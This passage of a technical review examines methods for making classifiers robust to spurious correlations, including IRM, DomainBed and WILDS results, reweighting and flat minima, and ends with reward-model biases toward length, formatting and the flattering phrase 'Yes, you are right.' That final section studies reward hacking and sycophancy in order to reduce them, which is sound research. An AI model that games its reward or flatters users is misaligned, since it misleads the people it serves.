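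An example with two spurious features shows why. In one environment their means for the positive class are 0.5 and 1, and in the other they are 1.5 and 0.5. The negative class has the opposite means, and every feature has a variance of 1. The first feature plus twice the second has a mean of 2.5 for the positive class in both environments, so this combination passes the test for invariance. It also predicts the label with 87% accuracy, compared with 84% for a stable feature with means of 1 and −1. In a new environment where the positive-class means are −0.5 and −1, the combination's accuracy falls to 13%. It would have failed the invariance test if there had been a third training environment with means of 1 and 1, because its mean there is 3.

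In general, each environment adds one equation that a spurious combination has to satisfy, and each spurious feature adds one coefficient to adjust. Photographs have many more features that might vary than there are environments to train on. Sampling more cases from the existing environments doesn't help, since the result already assumes unlimited data.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the input is a non-linear function of the features, a predictor can nearly minimise the IRM objective and still fail away from the training data. It uses the invariant features near the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. This is possible because, when there are many features, cases lie at almost the same distance from their environment's mean. With 1,000 independent features of variance 1, that distance is typically 31.6, give or take 0.7. Environments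 that are far apart therefore barely overlap, and the training penalty has almost no effect on predictions between or beyond them. If a test environment far from the training ones reverses the spurious correlations, the predictor's accuracy there is close to zero.

This result shows that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that training will find them. It also requires test environments far enough from the training ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar failures for penalties on unequal risks, including the one in *Risk Extrapolation*, so switching between these objectives doesn't avoid the problem.

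### A penalty that misses the invariant predictor

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, has a further weakness. It checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the risk in an environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, and used labels of 1 and −1. Shape indicates the wrong label in 10% of cases everywhere. Colour is wrong in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% of test cases. The table gives half the mean squared error of each method's best predictor:

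| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with only the scaling check | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The third predictor gives a score of 0.96 when both inputs indicate a positive label, and 0.29 when shape does and colour doesn't. Write f for the score and β for the share of cases in which colour is wrong. The scaling check requires

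E[f²] = E[fY].

Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that passes at 20% and 25% passes at every value of β, including the 90% in the test environment. In the first training environment, cases with a score of 0.96 have an average label of 0.95. In the test environment their average label is 0, but the predictor still passes because its scores of 0.29 are now much too low and the two errors cancel. Even infinitely many environments of this kind would not solve the problem.

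The three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers at a threshold of zero, because the sign of the score always follows shape. Only their confidence differs, which matters at other thresholds. At 0.5, the third predictor and the ordinary one both catch 72% of positives in the first training environment and 9% in the test environment. The predictor that satisfies the full constraint catches 90% in both.

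Kamath and colleagues found two more problems. A predictor that is invariant across whole populations may not look invariant in finite samples, where the observed relationships always differ a little. And when several invariant predictors exist, IRM selects the one with the lowest training loss, which can perform worse than another in new environments.

### When the search itself is too hard

Even when the data contain enough information to find the stable features, the search may take too long. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some datasets have exactly one stable, predictive direction, which an exhaustive search could find from a reasonable number of cases. But if a certain search problem is as hard as the paper assumes, no efficient algorithm can find that direction from the same data, even roughly. An algorithm is efficient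 here if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The result holds with as few as two environments.

The assumption is about finding a predictive direction that involves only a few of many inputs. Zhou and colleagues base it on related problems that researchers believe are hard, but they haven't derived it from those problems. The theorem is also about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a typical image or text dataset is this difficult.

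In their experiments with 20 features, of which 4 were stable, exhaustive search reached the target accuracy with up to 27 times fewer cases than the best efficient method. There are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20, but about 41 billion ways to choose 4 from 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues also find that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. In one linear model, the number of cases needed per environment is proportional to

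k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions, k of them stable, |E| is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the spurious relationships differ between environments. Doubling γ reduces the cases needed to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments halves the cases needed in each, so the total stays the same. If the spurious relationships are identical everywhere, no amount of data can separate them from the stable ones. The formula also assumes that the environments differ along every spurious direction, and ensuring this in general takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same number as in the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

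In a synthetic test, the algorithm identified 20% of the stable features when γ was 0.1 and all of them when γ was 0.6. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments before blaming the training method. If it hardly varies, collecting data under different conditions is more useful than collecting more data under the same ones.

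### Penalties that cover the wrong directions

The correlation between Z and the label isn't the only thing that can change. Inputs can also vary in ways that leave the label unchanged, as when a sensor becomes noisier. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, argues that a training penalty has to cover every direction in which inputs vary at deployment. If Δ is the change in an input, the matrix Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ] records these directions. The proposed loss is

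classification loss + λ E[Tr(JᵀJ Σ′)],

where J contains the slopes of the network's features with respect to its inputs. To a first approximation, the penalty is the average squared change in the features when the input moves along the directions in Σ′.

Rajput proves the claim for a linear model in which a penalty changes the coefficients from v to (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), only the first input varies at deployment, and λ is 10. A penalty on the first input reduces its coefficient from 0.6 to 0.029. A penalty on the second input leaves the first coefficient at 0.6, however large λ becomes. In this sense the claim is correct, and it follows almost immediately, because a penalty can't remove sensitivity along a direction it doesn't penalize.

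Rajput's practical advice has weaker support. When the directions are unknown, he recommends penalising all of them equally, and proves that this always makes the output vary less at deployment. In the example, the penalty shrinks both coefficients by a factor of 21, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.029, 0.038), so the model ranks every case as before and makes the same errors if the threshold is scaled to match. The output varies less only because it has been scaled down. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, where penalties can have more complicated effects.

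Rajput's controlled experiment used images of clothes with noise added in 16 known directions. Removing those directions raised accuracy on noisy images from 39.9% to 75.8%, while removing 16 wrong directions raised it only to 44.1%. In a broader comparison, at least one penalty beat ordinary training on each of the 15 measures, but the type of penalty varied between tasks, so it is hard to tell from these results whether covering the right directions caused the improvement. In another test, an existing method, virtual adversarial training, reached 81.7% accuracy under the worst shift, compared with 69.2% for Rajput's penalty.

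The principle also does not cover spurious correlations, the main subject of the other results in this section. A companion paper, *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026), shows that ordinary training always leaves a linear model with some sensitivity to a nuisance that helps predict the label.

The directions to cover have to be estimated, and a bad estimate can make a classifier worse. Rajput's *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (2026) proposes comparing the error in the estimated matrix Σ with the gap between its important and unimportant directions. If the error is 0.4 and the gap is 4, the ratio is 0.1, and the estimate is probably usable. If the error is the same but the gap is only 0.5, the ratio is 0.8, and random error could have mixed up the directions. On features from motion sensors, removing the estimated directions made the classifier worse in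 all six settings. A rule based on the ratio avoided most of this damage but beat doing nothing in only three of the six. On rotated images of clothes, where the directions were easier to identify, removing them helped in all six settings.

### Physics tests outside the training range

Physicists sometimes have to use a classifier at values of Z missing from its training data. When they look for a particle of known mass, they can simulate the signal, but they often take their background examples from a nearby range of masses, called a sideband, where the particle doesn't appear. *New approaches for boosting to uniformity* tests what happens when a classifier trained this way has to reject background at the particle's own mass.

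The test used simulated decays of a D meson, with background from a sideband between 1.75 and 1.85 GeV and a threshold that let through 10% of that background. At the signal mass, AdaBoost let through about three times as large a share of background as in the sideband. Several inputs were correlated with mass, so the classifier had learned to reject sideband background partly because its mass was too low. Out of 1,000 background candidates at the signal mass, a physicist relying on the sideband would expect 100 to pass, but about 300 would, and the extra 200 could look like real decays.

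uBoost reduced the excess but didn't remove it. The classifier with the flatness loss let through similar shares of background in the sideband and at the signal mass, although training had enforced uniformity only in the sideband. *New approaches* cautions that a flat response in the training range doesn't guarantee one outside it. The result is still encouraging for nearby masses, where the inputs probably depend on mass in much the same way.

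A classifier that rejects background uniformly may still fail to recognise the signal at new masses. Dolan and Ore (2021), in *Meta-learning and data augmentation for mass-generalised jet taggers*, trained networks to distinguish jets produced by a hypothetical heavy particle from ordinary jets. They simulated particle masses from 150 to 600 GeV in steps of 50 GeV, trained mostly on the lowest masses, and tested on all of them. A network trained only at 150 GeV performed barely better than chance when tested at 600 GeV.

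Planing made the scores for ordinary jets depend least on mass, but it only somewhat improved performance at new masses when the training masses were all low. A penalty on the size of the network's weights worked much better, even though it didn't use mass. Planing did best when the training masses were 150 and 600 GeV and the network had to work at masses between them.

Dolan and Ore's most effective change was to rescale each jet so that the average distance between the leading particle and the others was always the same. The heavy particle decays into two smaller sprays, and before rescaling, the angle between them is about twice the particle's mass divided by its momentum. At a momentum of 1,200 GeV, the angle is about 0.25 for a mass of 150 GeV and 1.0 for 600 GeV, so a network trained on lower masses doesn't learn what jets at higher masses look like. With rescaling alone, networks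 kept more than 90% of the AUROC of a network trained at the test mass. Two more elaborate methods, which used held-out masses during training, added little.

The rescaled networks also depended less on mass, although they were trained without a penalty for mass dependence. A score can have the same distribution for ordinary jets at every mass and still fail to distinguish them from the signal at masses missing from training. Dolan and Ore had the advantage that physicists know how a jet changes with mass, so they could build this knowledge into the inputs.

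## Do these methods beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

By 2020, researchers had proposed more than thirty methods for training classifiers to work in new environments, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a benchmark called DomainBed to compare eight of these methods with ordinary training under identical conditions. When they tuned ordinary training carefully, none of the eight clearly beat it. This result made many researchers more sceptical of the penalties, and many later papers propose explanations for it.

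### DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each with three to six environments. One dataset contains coloured MNIST digits and another contains rotated ones. PACS shows the same kinds of object in paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals from cameras in different places. DomainBed holds out each environment in turn for testing and trains on the others.

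Besides ordinary training, the comparison included group DRO, IRM, CORAL, an MMD penalty on features and two domain-adversarial networks. It also included Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and MLDG, which rehearses for new environments by holding some out during training. For each method and hidden environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for six of the nine methods:

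| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point on average, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results, for example with 85.7% compared with 84.5% on PACS. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, tuned it carefully and varied the training images more. They accept that the same changes might also improve other methods.

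For the five datasets without digits, DomainBed's ordinary training already included a simple way to make networks less sensitive to some nuisance variables. The training code randomly cropped and flipped the images, changed their colours and turned some of them grey. A network that sees the same object in many colours is less likely to rely on colour.

IRM reached 69.2% in the last column only because of the coloured digits, where it scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69% and ordinary training about 71%. So IRM helped substantially only on the problem its inventors had designed, and only when the tester chose the settings using the test environment.

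### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether their datasets were realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply collect and label a few cartoons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which conditions change as they do in practice. They compared ordinary training with CORAL, IRM and group DRO. Four of the datasets show the pattern:

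| Task | Test conditions | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Identifying wild animals | New cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Predicting review ratings | New users | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | The worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

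The percentages measure different things. For animals, the score combines precision with the true positive rate and gives every species equal weight. For reviews, the score is the accuracy for a user at the 10th percentile, so nine in ten users get better predictions. The other two rows give ordinary accuracy.

Accuracy falls substantially when conditions change. The tumour classifier was right 93.2% of the time on slides from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% of the time at the new one. A drop could also mean that the new cases are harder, so Koh and colleagues checked this where they could by adding data from the test conditions to the training set. For finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, this raised accuracy on the same test images from 49.6% to 63.3%. This shows that a network can learn the task in the new fields, so the gap comes from the change in conditions.

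The penalties did not close such gaps, although Koh and colleagues chose the settings using a separate validation set with its own change of conditions. The tumour results had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across repeated runs, so the order of the methods there may be due to chance. The animal results varied less, and there IRM scored half as high as ordinary training. The whole animal dataset covers 323 cameras, so a shortage of environments is unlikely to be the only problem. A penalty weight close to zero should have given nearly the same result as ordinary training, so the weights in the search were probably all too large.

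The toxic comments are the exception. Ordinary training classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average but only 56.0% in the worst group, which was a small part of the training data. Group DRO raised this to 70.0% by giving that group more weight. CORAL and IRM also improved the result, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their software, which drew extra examples from small groups for both methods, and the penalties added little.

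The DomainBed and WILDS figures date from 2020, but in 2025 *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* still said that IRM and its variants often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training.

Scores from large pretrained models are harder to interpret because DomainBed has no rule about the leak through pretraining that Yu and colleagues warn about. Many current image models were trained on huge collections of web images, which include paintings, cartoons and sketches. Such a model may do well on the sketches in PACS because its pretraining data included millions of sketches. In that case, its score is little evidence of how it would handle an environment absent from that data, or of whether a penalty would help there.

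### Do the benchmarks contain the right shift?

A penalty against spurious correlations can help only if the network would otherwise rely on a correlation that changes between training and testing. Most DomainBed datasets do not meet this condition. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that in such datasets the features specific to an environment do not correlate with the classes. In PACS, for example, dogs and horses both appear as sketches, so the style of a picture does not indicate which animal it shows. A network may classify sketches poorly, but not because it learned to associate their style with a particular animal.

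*Spawrious* (2023) makes the same criticism of every DomainBed dataset except the coloured digits. It also examines the satellite images in WILDS, where the mix of land uses differs between Africa and other regions, so a network could learn to guess land use from the region. But the test images all come from later years, and the link between region and land use is not reversed in them.

Even the coloured digits test for a shortcut only when one particular environment of the three is hidden. Colour predicts the label correctly in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three environments, and shape does so in at most 75%. When the third environment is hidden, colour is right in 85% of the training images, so ordinary training relies on it and scores about 10% in the test. When either of the others is hidden, the training data include the third environment, where colour is usually wrong. Colour is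 then right in only 45% or 50% of the training images, so ordinary training uses shape and can score about 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to the 52.0% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows that results depend heavily on the choice of environments. It added a fourth environment to the coloured digits. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the added environment, colour was still right in 80% of the training images with the reversed environment held out, and the tested methods did badly on that held-out environment. When colour matched only 20% of the time, it was right in 63% of the training images, less often than shape, and the gap between the worst environment and the typical one almost disappeared. Collecting one environment in which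 the shortcut fails can therefore serve the same purpose as a penalty.

In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues turned this criticism into a test in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, networks that are more accurate in the training conditions are also more accurate in the test conditions. A harmful shortcut should produce the opposite pattern. For example, the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in training but less accurate in the test. The researchers found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined lack this reversal, and they conclude that these benchmarks cannot measure resistance to spurious correlations.

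Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks built to contain such correlations also disagree. In published results for 22 methods, the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

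- Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should rank methods in the same way as similar benchmarks do.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one network normally and another with more weight on small groups, then compare how much probability each gives to the correct labels in the worst group:

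K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ordinary network)].

A high K means that the spurious correlation causes much of the task's difficulty. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where the reweighted network did worse than the ordinary one. The two benchmarks apparently measure different problems, which could explain why they rank the methods differently. ImageNetBG, a set of photographs for studying the effect of backgrounds, failed all three requirements. The standard deviation of ordinary training's accuracy across groups was only 0.65 points on ImageNetBG, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

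An accuracy gap between groups can have causes other than spurious correlations. Koh and colleagues studied police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly by race and location. Training separate models on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, which suggests that the data for those groups were noisier, a problem that no penalty for spurious correlations could correct.

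Nastl and Hardt also found evidence against the idea that causes make better predictors in practice. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), they studied 16 tasks with tabular data from areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they compared a model that used only the inputs that plausibly influence the outcome with a model that used all the inputs. The model with all the inputs was more accurate in every task, in both the training domain and the new one. A likely reason is that the other inputs carried useful information and their relation to the outcome did not change enough to cancel the benefit. If that relation had reversed, as it does for colour in the digits, the result could have been different.

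### Shortcuts in text

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They began with artificial data and an artificial bias, then put an artificial bias into real data, and finally used real data with its own biases. In the realistic settings, IRM was only slightly better than ordinary training. Its results also varied with the random seed, the size of the dataset, and how common and how strong the bias was.

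The choice of environments was part of the problem. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, note that Dranker and colleagues saw little benefit from IRM when the environments were natural genres of text. IRM did better when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Two genres can have very different vocabulary and still contain the same shortcut to the same degree, in which case IRM cannot detect it.

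Grunenwald and colleagues constructed their environments so that the shortcut did vary. They used book reviews, news articles and film plots, and created shortcuts in three ways. In one, the label determined which extra word they inserted into the text. In another, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the word. In the third, they kept more of the examples in which an existing feature agreed with the label. They reversed the shortcut in the test data. For film plots, where the task was to tell thrillers from romances, the accuracies were:

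| Source of the shortcut | Ordinary, shortcut holds | IRM, shortcut holds | Ordinary, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| A hidden factor | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM beat ordinary training by 7 to 58 points in all nine combinations of text and shortcut when the shortcut reversed, but trailed it by 2 to 12 points in all nine when the shortcut held. IRM's advantage tended to grow as the two training environments differed more.

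A second experiment used a correlation that already existed, between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues paired mostly male professions with mostly female ones and sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one environment, 80% in the other and never in the test data. Across ten pairs, IRM raised average test accuracy from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for similar professions, which are harder to tell apart without gender cues. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

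IRM was less successful when the shortcut carried meaning of its own. In a set of film reviews, some positive reviews had Morgan Freeman's name added and some negative ones had Adam Sandler's. When the name contradicted the review, accuracy was 57.4% with ordinary training and 67.1% with IRM at a penalty weight of 100. But accuracy on reviews without an added name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weight of 10 removed less of the dependence on names but gave slightly better overall test accuracy than ordinary training.

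In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. This made the comparison fair, because both methods adjusted the same few parameters. It also avoided the memorisation that weakens IRM in large networks, so the results may overstate how well IRM would work if the whole language model were trained. The researchers did not compare IRM with reweighting or other methods that use labels for the shortcut.

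Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained whole language models, each with about a billion parameters. In one experiment, 99% of the training examples contained a shortcut: negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Singh fitted one probe for sentiment and another for the shortcut, then measured the cosine of the angle between their directions. A cosine of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and a higher value means the model represents sentiment and capitals more similarly. The training penalty discouraged this overlap.

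For the capitals, the penalty reduced the cosine in one model from 0.28 to 0.07 and raised accuracy on normal text from 69.6% to 79.6%. In another experiment, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2". The cosine was already below 0.01 without the penalty, and adding it brought no meaningful improvement. Measuring the cosine before training may therefore show whether the penalty is likely to help, but the evidence is weak. Singh used one random seed, and all four gains reported for two models and two shortcuts are exactly 10.0 points, which is surprising for separate measurements.

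### Reweighting and retraining the last layer

If the groups are known, the simplest alternative to a penalty is to give each group the same total weight in the loss. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups, so each of the 56 images of a water bird on land gets a weight of 4,795/(4 × 56), or about 21. Resampling has a similar effect by drawing images from small groups more often. Like group DRO, both methods help much less once a large network has memorised the training data.

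Retraining only the last layer avoids some of this problem. Researchers first train a network normally, then freeze everything except its last layer and train a new last layer on held-out data in which all groups are equally common. Suppose the network represents both the bird's shape and the background. The background predicts the label well in the original data, so the original last layer relies on it. In the balanced data, water birds appear on land as often as on water, so the new last layer has to use shape. This works only if the network has already learned to represent shape. Grunenwald and colleagues improved results by training a linear classifier on fixed features, which suggests that pretrained networks often represent what is needed for the task.

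Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, compared these approaches with a more elaborate one. They used an image generator to put each object in front of new backgrounds, trained the network to represent all versions of the same object similarly, and finished with group DRO. The worst-group accuracies were:

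| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

Retraining the last layer gave almost the same result as the generated backgrounds on two of the three datasets and needed far less computation. The generated backgrounds were clearly better only on MetaShift, where the task is to recognise cats and dogs in unusual surroundings. Bell and colleagues found last-layer retraining to be the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. The NICO++ results probably differ between the two studies because they used different versions of the dataset. The 22 methods in Bell and colleagues' data averaged only 37.8% on NICO++, half of what ordinary training scores in the table, so the two studies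 cannot have used the same task.

Bell and colleagues found that reweighting, resampling, group DRO and a related method that retrains the classifier had the most consistently high worst-group accuracy across the benchmarks. They suggest picking the method that did best on the benchmark with the most similar K. In six of eight tests, choosing this way beat using the method with the best average over all benchmarks, but the average gain was only 0.3 points. Always resampling would have scored another 0.5 points higher on average, mostly because choosing by K did badly on MetaShift. On this evidence, resampling is a good first choice when the groups are known.

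### Flat minima

Other competing methods use neither groups nor environments. They look for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. The hope is that new conditions affect the loss in roughly the same way as a small change to the weights, and so have little effect there.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, builds this into the objective:

minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε),

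where w is the set of weights, L is the training loss and ρ is the size of the changes considered. Each training step first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the slope there, then returns to the original weights and applies that slope. This takes about twice as long as an ordinary step. For example, a narrow valley might have a loss of 50w² and a wide one a loss of 0.05 + 0.5w², with w measured from the bottom of each. Ordinary training prefers the narrow valley, whose lowest loss is zero. With ρ = 0.1, the worst nearby loss is 0.5 in the narrow valley and 0.055 in the wide one, so SAM prefers the wide one.

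In 2021, Cha and colleagues introduced SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), which trains a network normally and averages its weights over many consecutive steps. The averaging begins when validation loss stops improving and ends when it starts to rise clearly, a sign of overfitting. The weights move around within a region of low loss, and their average tends to lie nearer its centre. On the five DomainBed datasets without digits, SWAD raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 66.9%, while SAM reached 64.5%. SWAD doesn't need environment labels, and none of the penalties that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested came close to its 2.7-point gain.

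It is less clear that flatness causes the improvement. *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) measured sharpness in networks trained on images and text, and found that it did not reliably predict accuracy on new data. In several cases, the sharper networks did better under changed conditions. SWAD's gain may therefore come from the averaging itself, which cancels some of the random variation between training steps. Neither method can recognise a shortcut. If colour predicts the label in all the training data, a network that uses colour can lie in a very flat minimum.

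### When a penalty is worth its cost

Penalties beat ordinary training when the shortcut is strong enough that ordinary training relies on it, weakens or reverses in deployment, and varies between the training environments. The first two conditions are strict. In the clinical experiments in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, methods that use several environments beat ordinary training significantly only when the artificial correlation was so extreme that ordinary training did worse than chance after it reversed. Even then, these methods performed far worse than a network trained on data without the correlation.

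How likely the shortcut is to fail also matters, because a penalty costs accuracy while the shortcut still works. If a share p of future cases comes from conditions in which the shortcut has reversed and the rest resemble the training data, the penalty improves overall accuracy when

p > loss / (loss + gain),

where the loss is the accuracy it costs while the shortcut holds and the gain is what it adds after a reversal. For the film plots with a shortcut generated by the label, IRM lost 2.2 points and gained 58.1, so it pays off once p exceeds 4%. For news articles with a shortcut created by selection, it lost 4.5 points and gained 8.0, so p would have to exceed 36%. The other seven experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues fall between these values. If worst-group accuracy matters more than the average, a penalty can be worthwhile at a lower p.

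Before adding a penalty, a developer can check for a harmful shortcut by training a classifier normally and testing it on cases where the suspected shortcut points to the wrong label. If the classifier makes few additional errors on those cases, a penalty has little to correct. If it makes many and the developer can label the groups, resampling or retraining the last layer is easier to tune than a penalty. IRM and similar penalties are most useful when nobody can label the groups but the developer knows that the training environments differ in how well the shortcut predicts the label.

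## Can reward models be made insensitive to length and flattery?

A reward model gives scores to a language model's answers. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the scores r₁ and r₂ determine how likely people are to choose the first answer:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

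A 1-point lead in score means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. The loss is the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Developers then use the scores to train the language model with a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The main nuisance variables are the length of an answer, its formatting and its agreement with the user. Reward models easily learn to rely on these. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added false labels to a set of about 72,000 comparisons, so that in 0.7% of the training pairs an answer in bold type was labelled better than the same answer without it. The resulting reward model favoured bold answers 89% of the time.

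### Why a small bias grows

An ordinary classifier doesn't change the cases it receives, but a reward model does, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores well. Training usually maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model),

where KL measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original's. In the exact solution, the probability of each answer is its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

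Suppose that the original answers have normally distributed lengths with a standard deviation of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), that quality is unrelated to length, and that the reward rises by 0.05 for every 100 tokens. This bias is hard to notice in a comparison, since it gives an answer 100 tokens longer only a 51% chance of winning. But the average length in the exact solution rises by the slope times the variance divided by β. With β = 0.01, a setting that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, the increase is 0.0005 × 10,000/0.01 = 500 tokens. Real training usually stops before reaching that solution, so the increase would be smaller.

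The new answers would also be five standard deviations longer than the typical original, and the reward model was trained on almost no answers that long. A penalty computed on the original answers can't ensure uniformity at that length.

An experiment in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reinforcement learning can amplify a reward model's flaws. Given pairs of maths solutions, an ordinary reward model picked the correct one 67.9% of the time, and InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the model's internal representation, 66.1%. The language model solved 66.9% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it solved 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 48.0% with InfoRM, although the decline did not show in InfoRM's own scores. Many solutions from the model trained with InfoRM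 broke off before the final answer or did not give it in the required format. The reward models that Yang and colleagues used for comparison gave longer solutions lower scores, which may have contributed. Length bias can therefore favour short answers as well as long ones.

### Matching rewards across lengths

Wang and colleagues sort answers into 10, 20 or 30 bins by length. They add a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel measure of how much two sets of scores differ, between every pair of bins:

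loss = average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′).

Ten bins make 45 pairs, and 30 bins make 435. With 30 bins, a batch of 128 comparisons has fewer than nine answers per bin on average.

This unconditional version aims at independence. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to the chosen answers and the rejected ones, which resembles separation.

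A reward model can satisfy either version and still favor longer answers, because the bins mix answers to different questions. Suppose a simple question has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, with scores of 1 and 2, and a hard question has answers of 200 and 300 tokens, with scores of 0 and 1. The average score is 1 at every length, but the longer answer to each question scores one point higher. With many questions and normally distributed lengths, even the distribution of scores can be the same at every length. The preference loss doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to all scores for one question leaves every comparison unchanged.

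Wang and colleagues ran a test that would detect this problem. They used reward models to rank 50 answers to the same question, and the models trained with a larger λ gave higher ranks to shorter answers. The penalty therefore affects comparisons between answers to the same question, but a reward model that consistently ranked shorter answers higher would have a length bias of its own.

They also trained 60 language models using these rewards and 56 using an ordinary reward model, in most cases with a direct deduction for length. With either version of the penalty, the trained models' answers beat the starting model's answers more often than with the ordinary rewards.

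### A test of flattery

To study flattery, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected one otherwise. After reinforcement learning, they generated 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

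The improvement may be smaller than it looks. A language model that used the phrase in 97% of its answers, independently each time, would use it in all 50 answers for only 22% of prompts. The users in these prompts also suggested the correct answer every time, so the phrase was true. The experiment tests whether a penalty can remove a stock phrase, and gives little evidence about whether it can reduce agreement with false claims.

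The conditional penalty's advantage fits the causal rule of Veitch and colleagues, who recommend separation when the label causes the text. In this experiment, the researchers inserted the phrase according to the label, so the label determined part of the text. In ordinary preference data, raters read the answers before they choose, so the same penalty might not be best.

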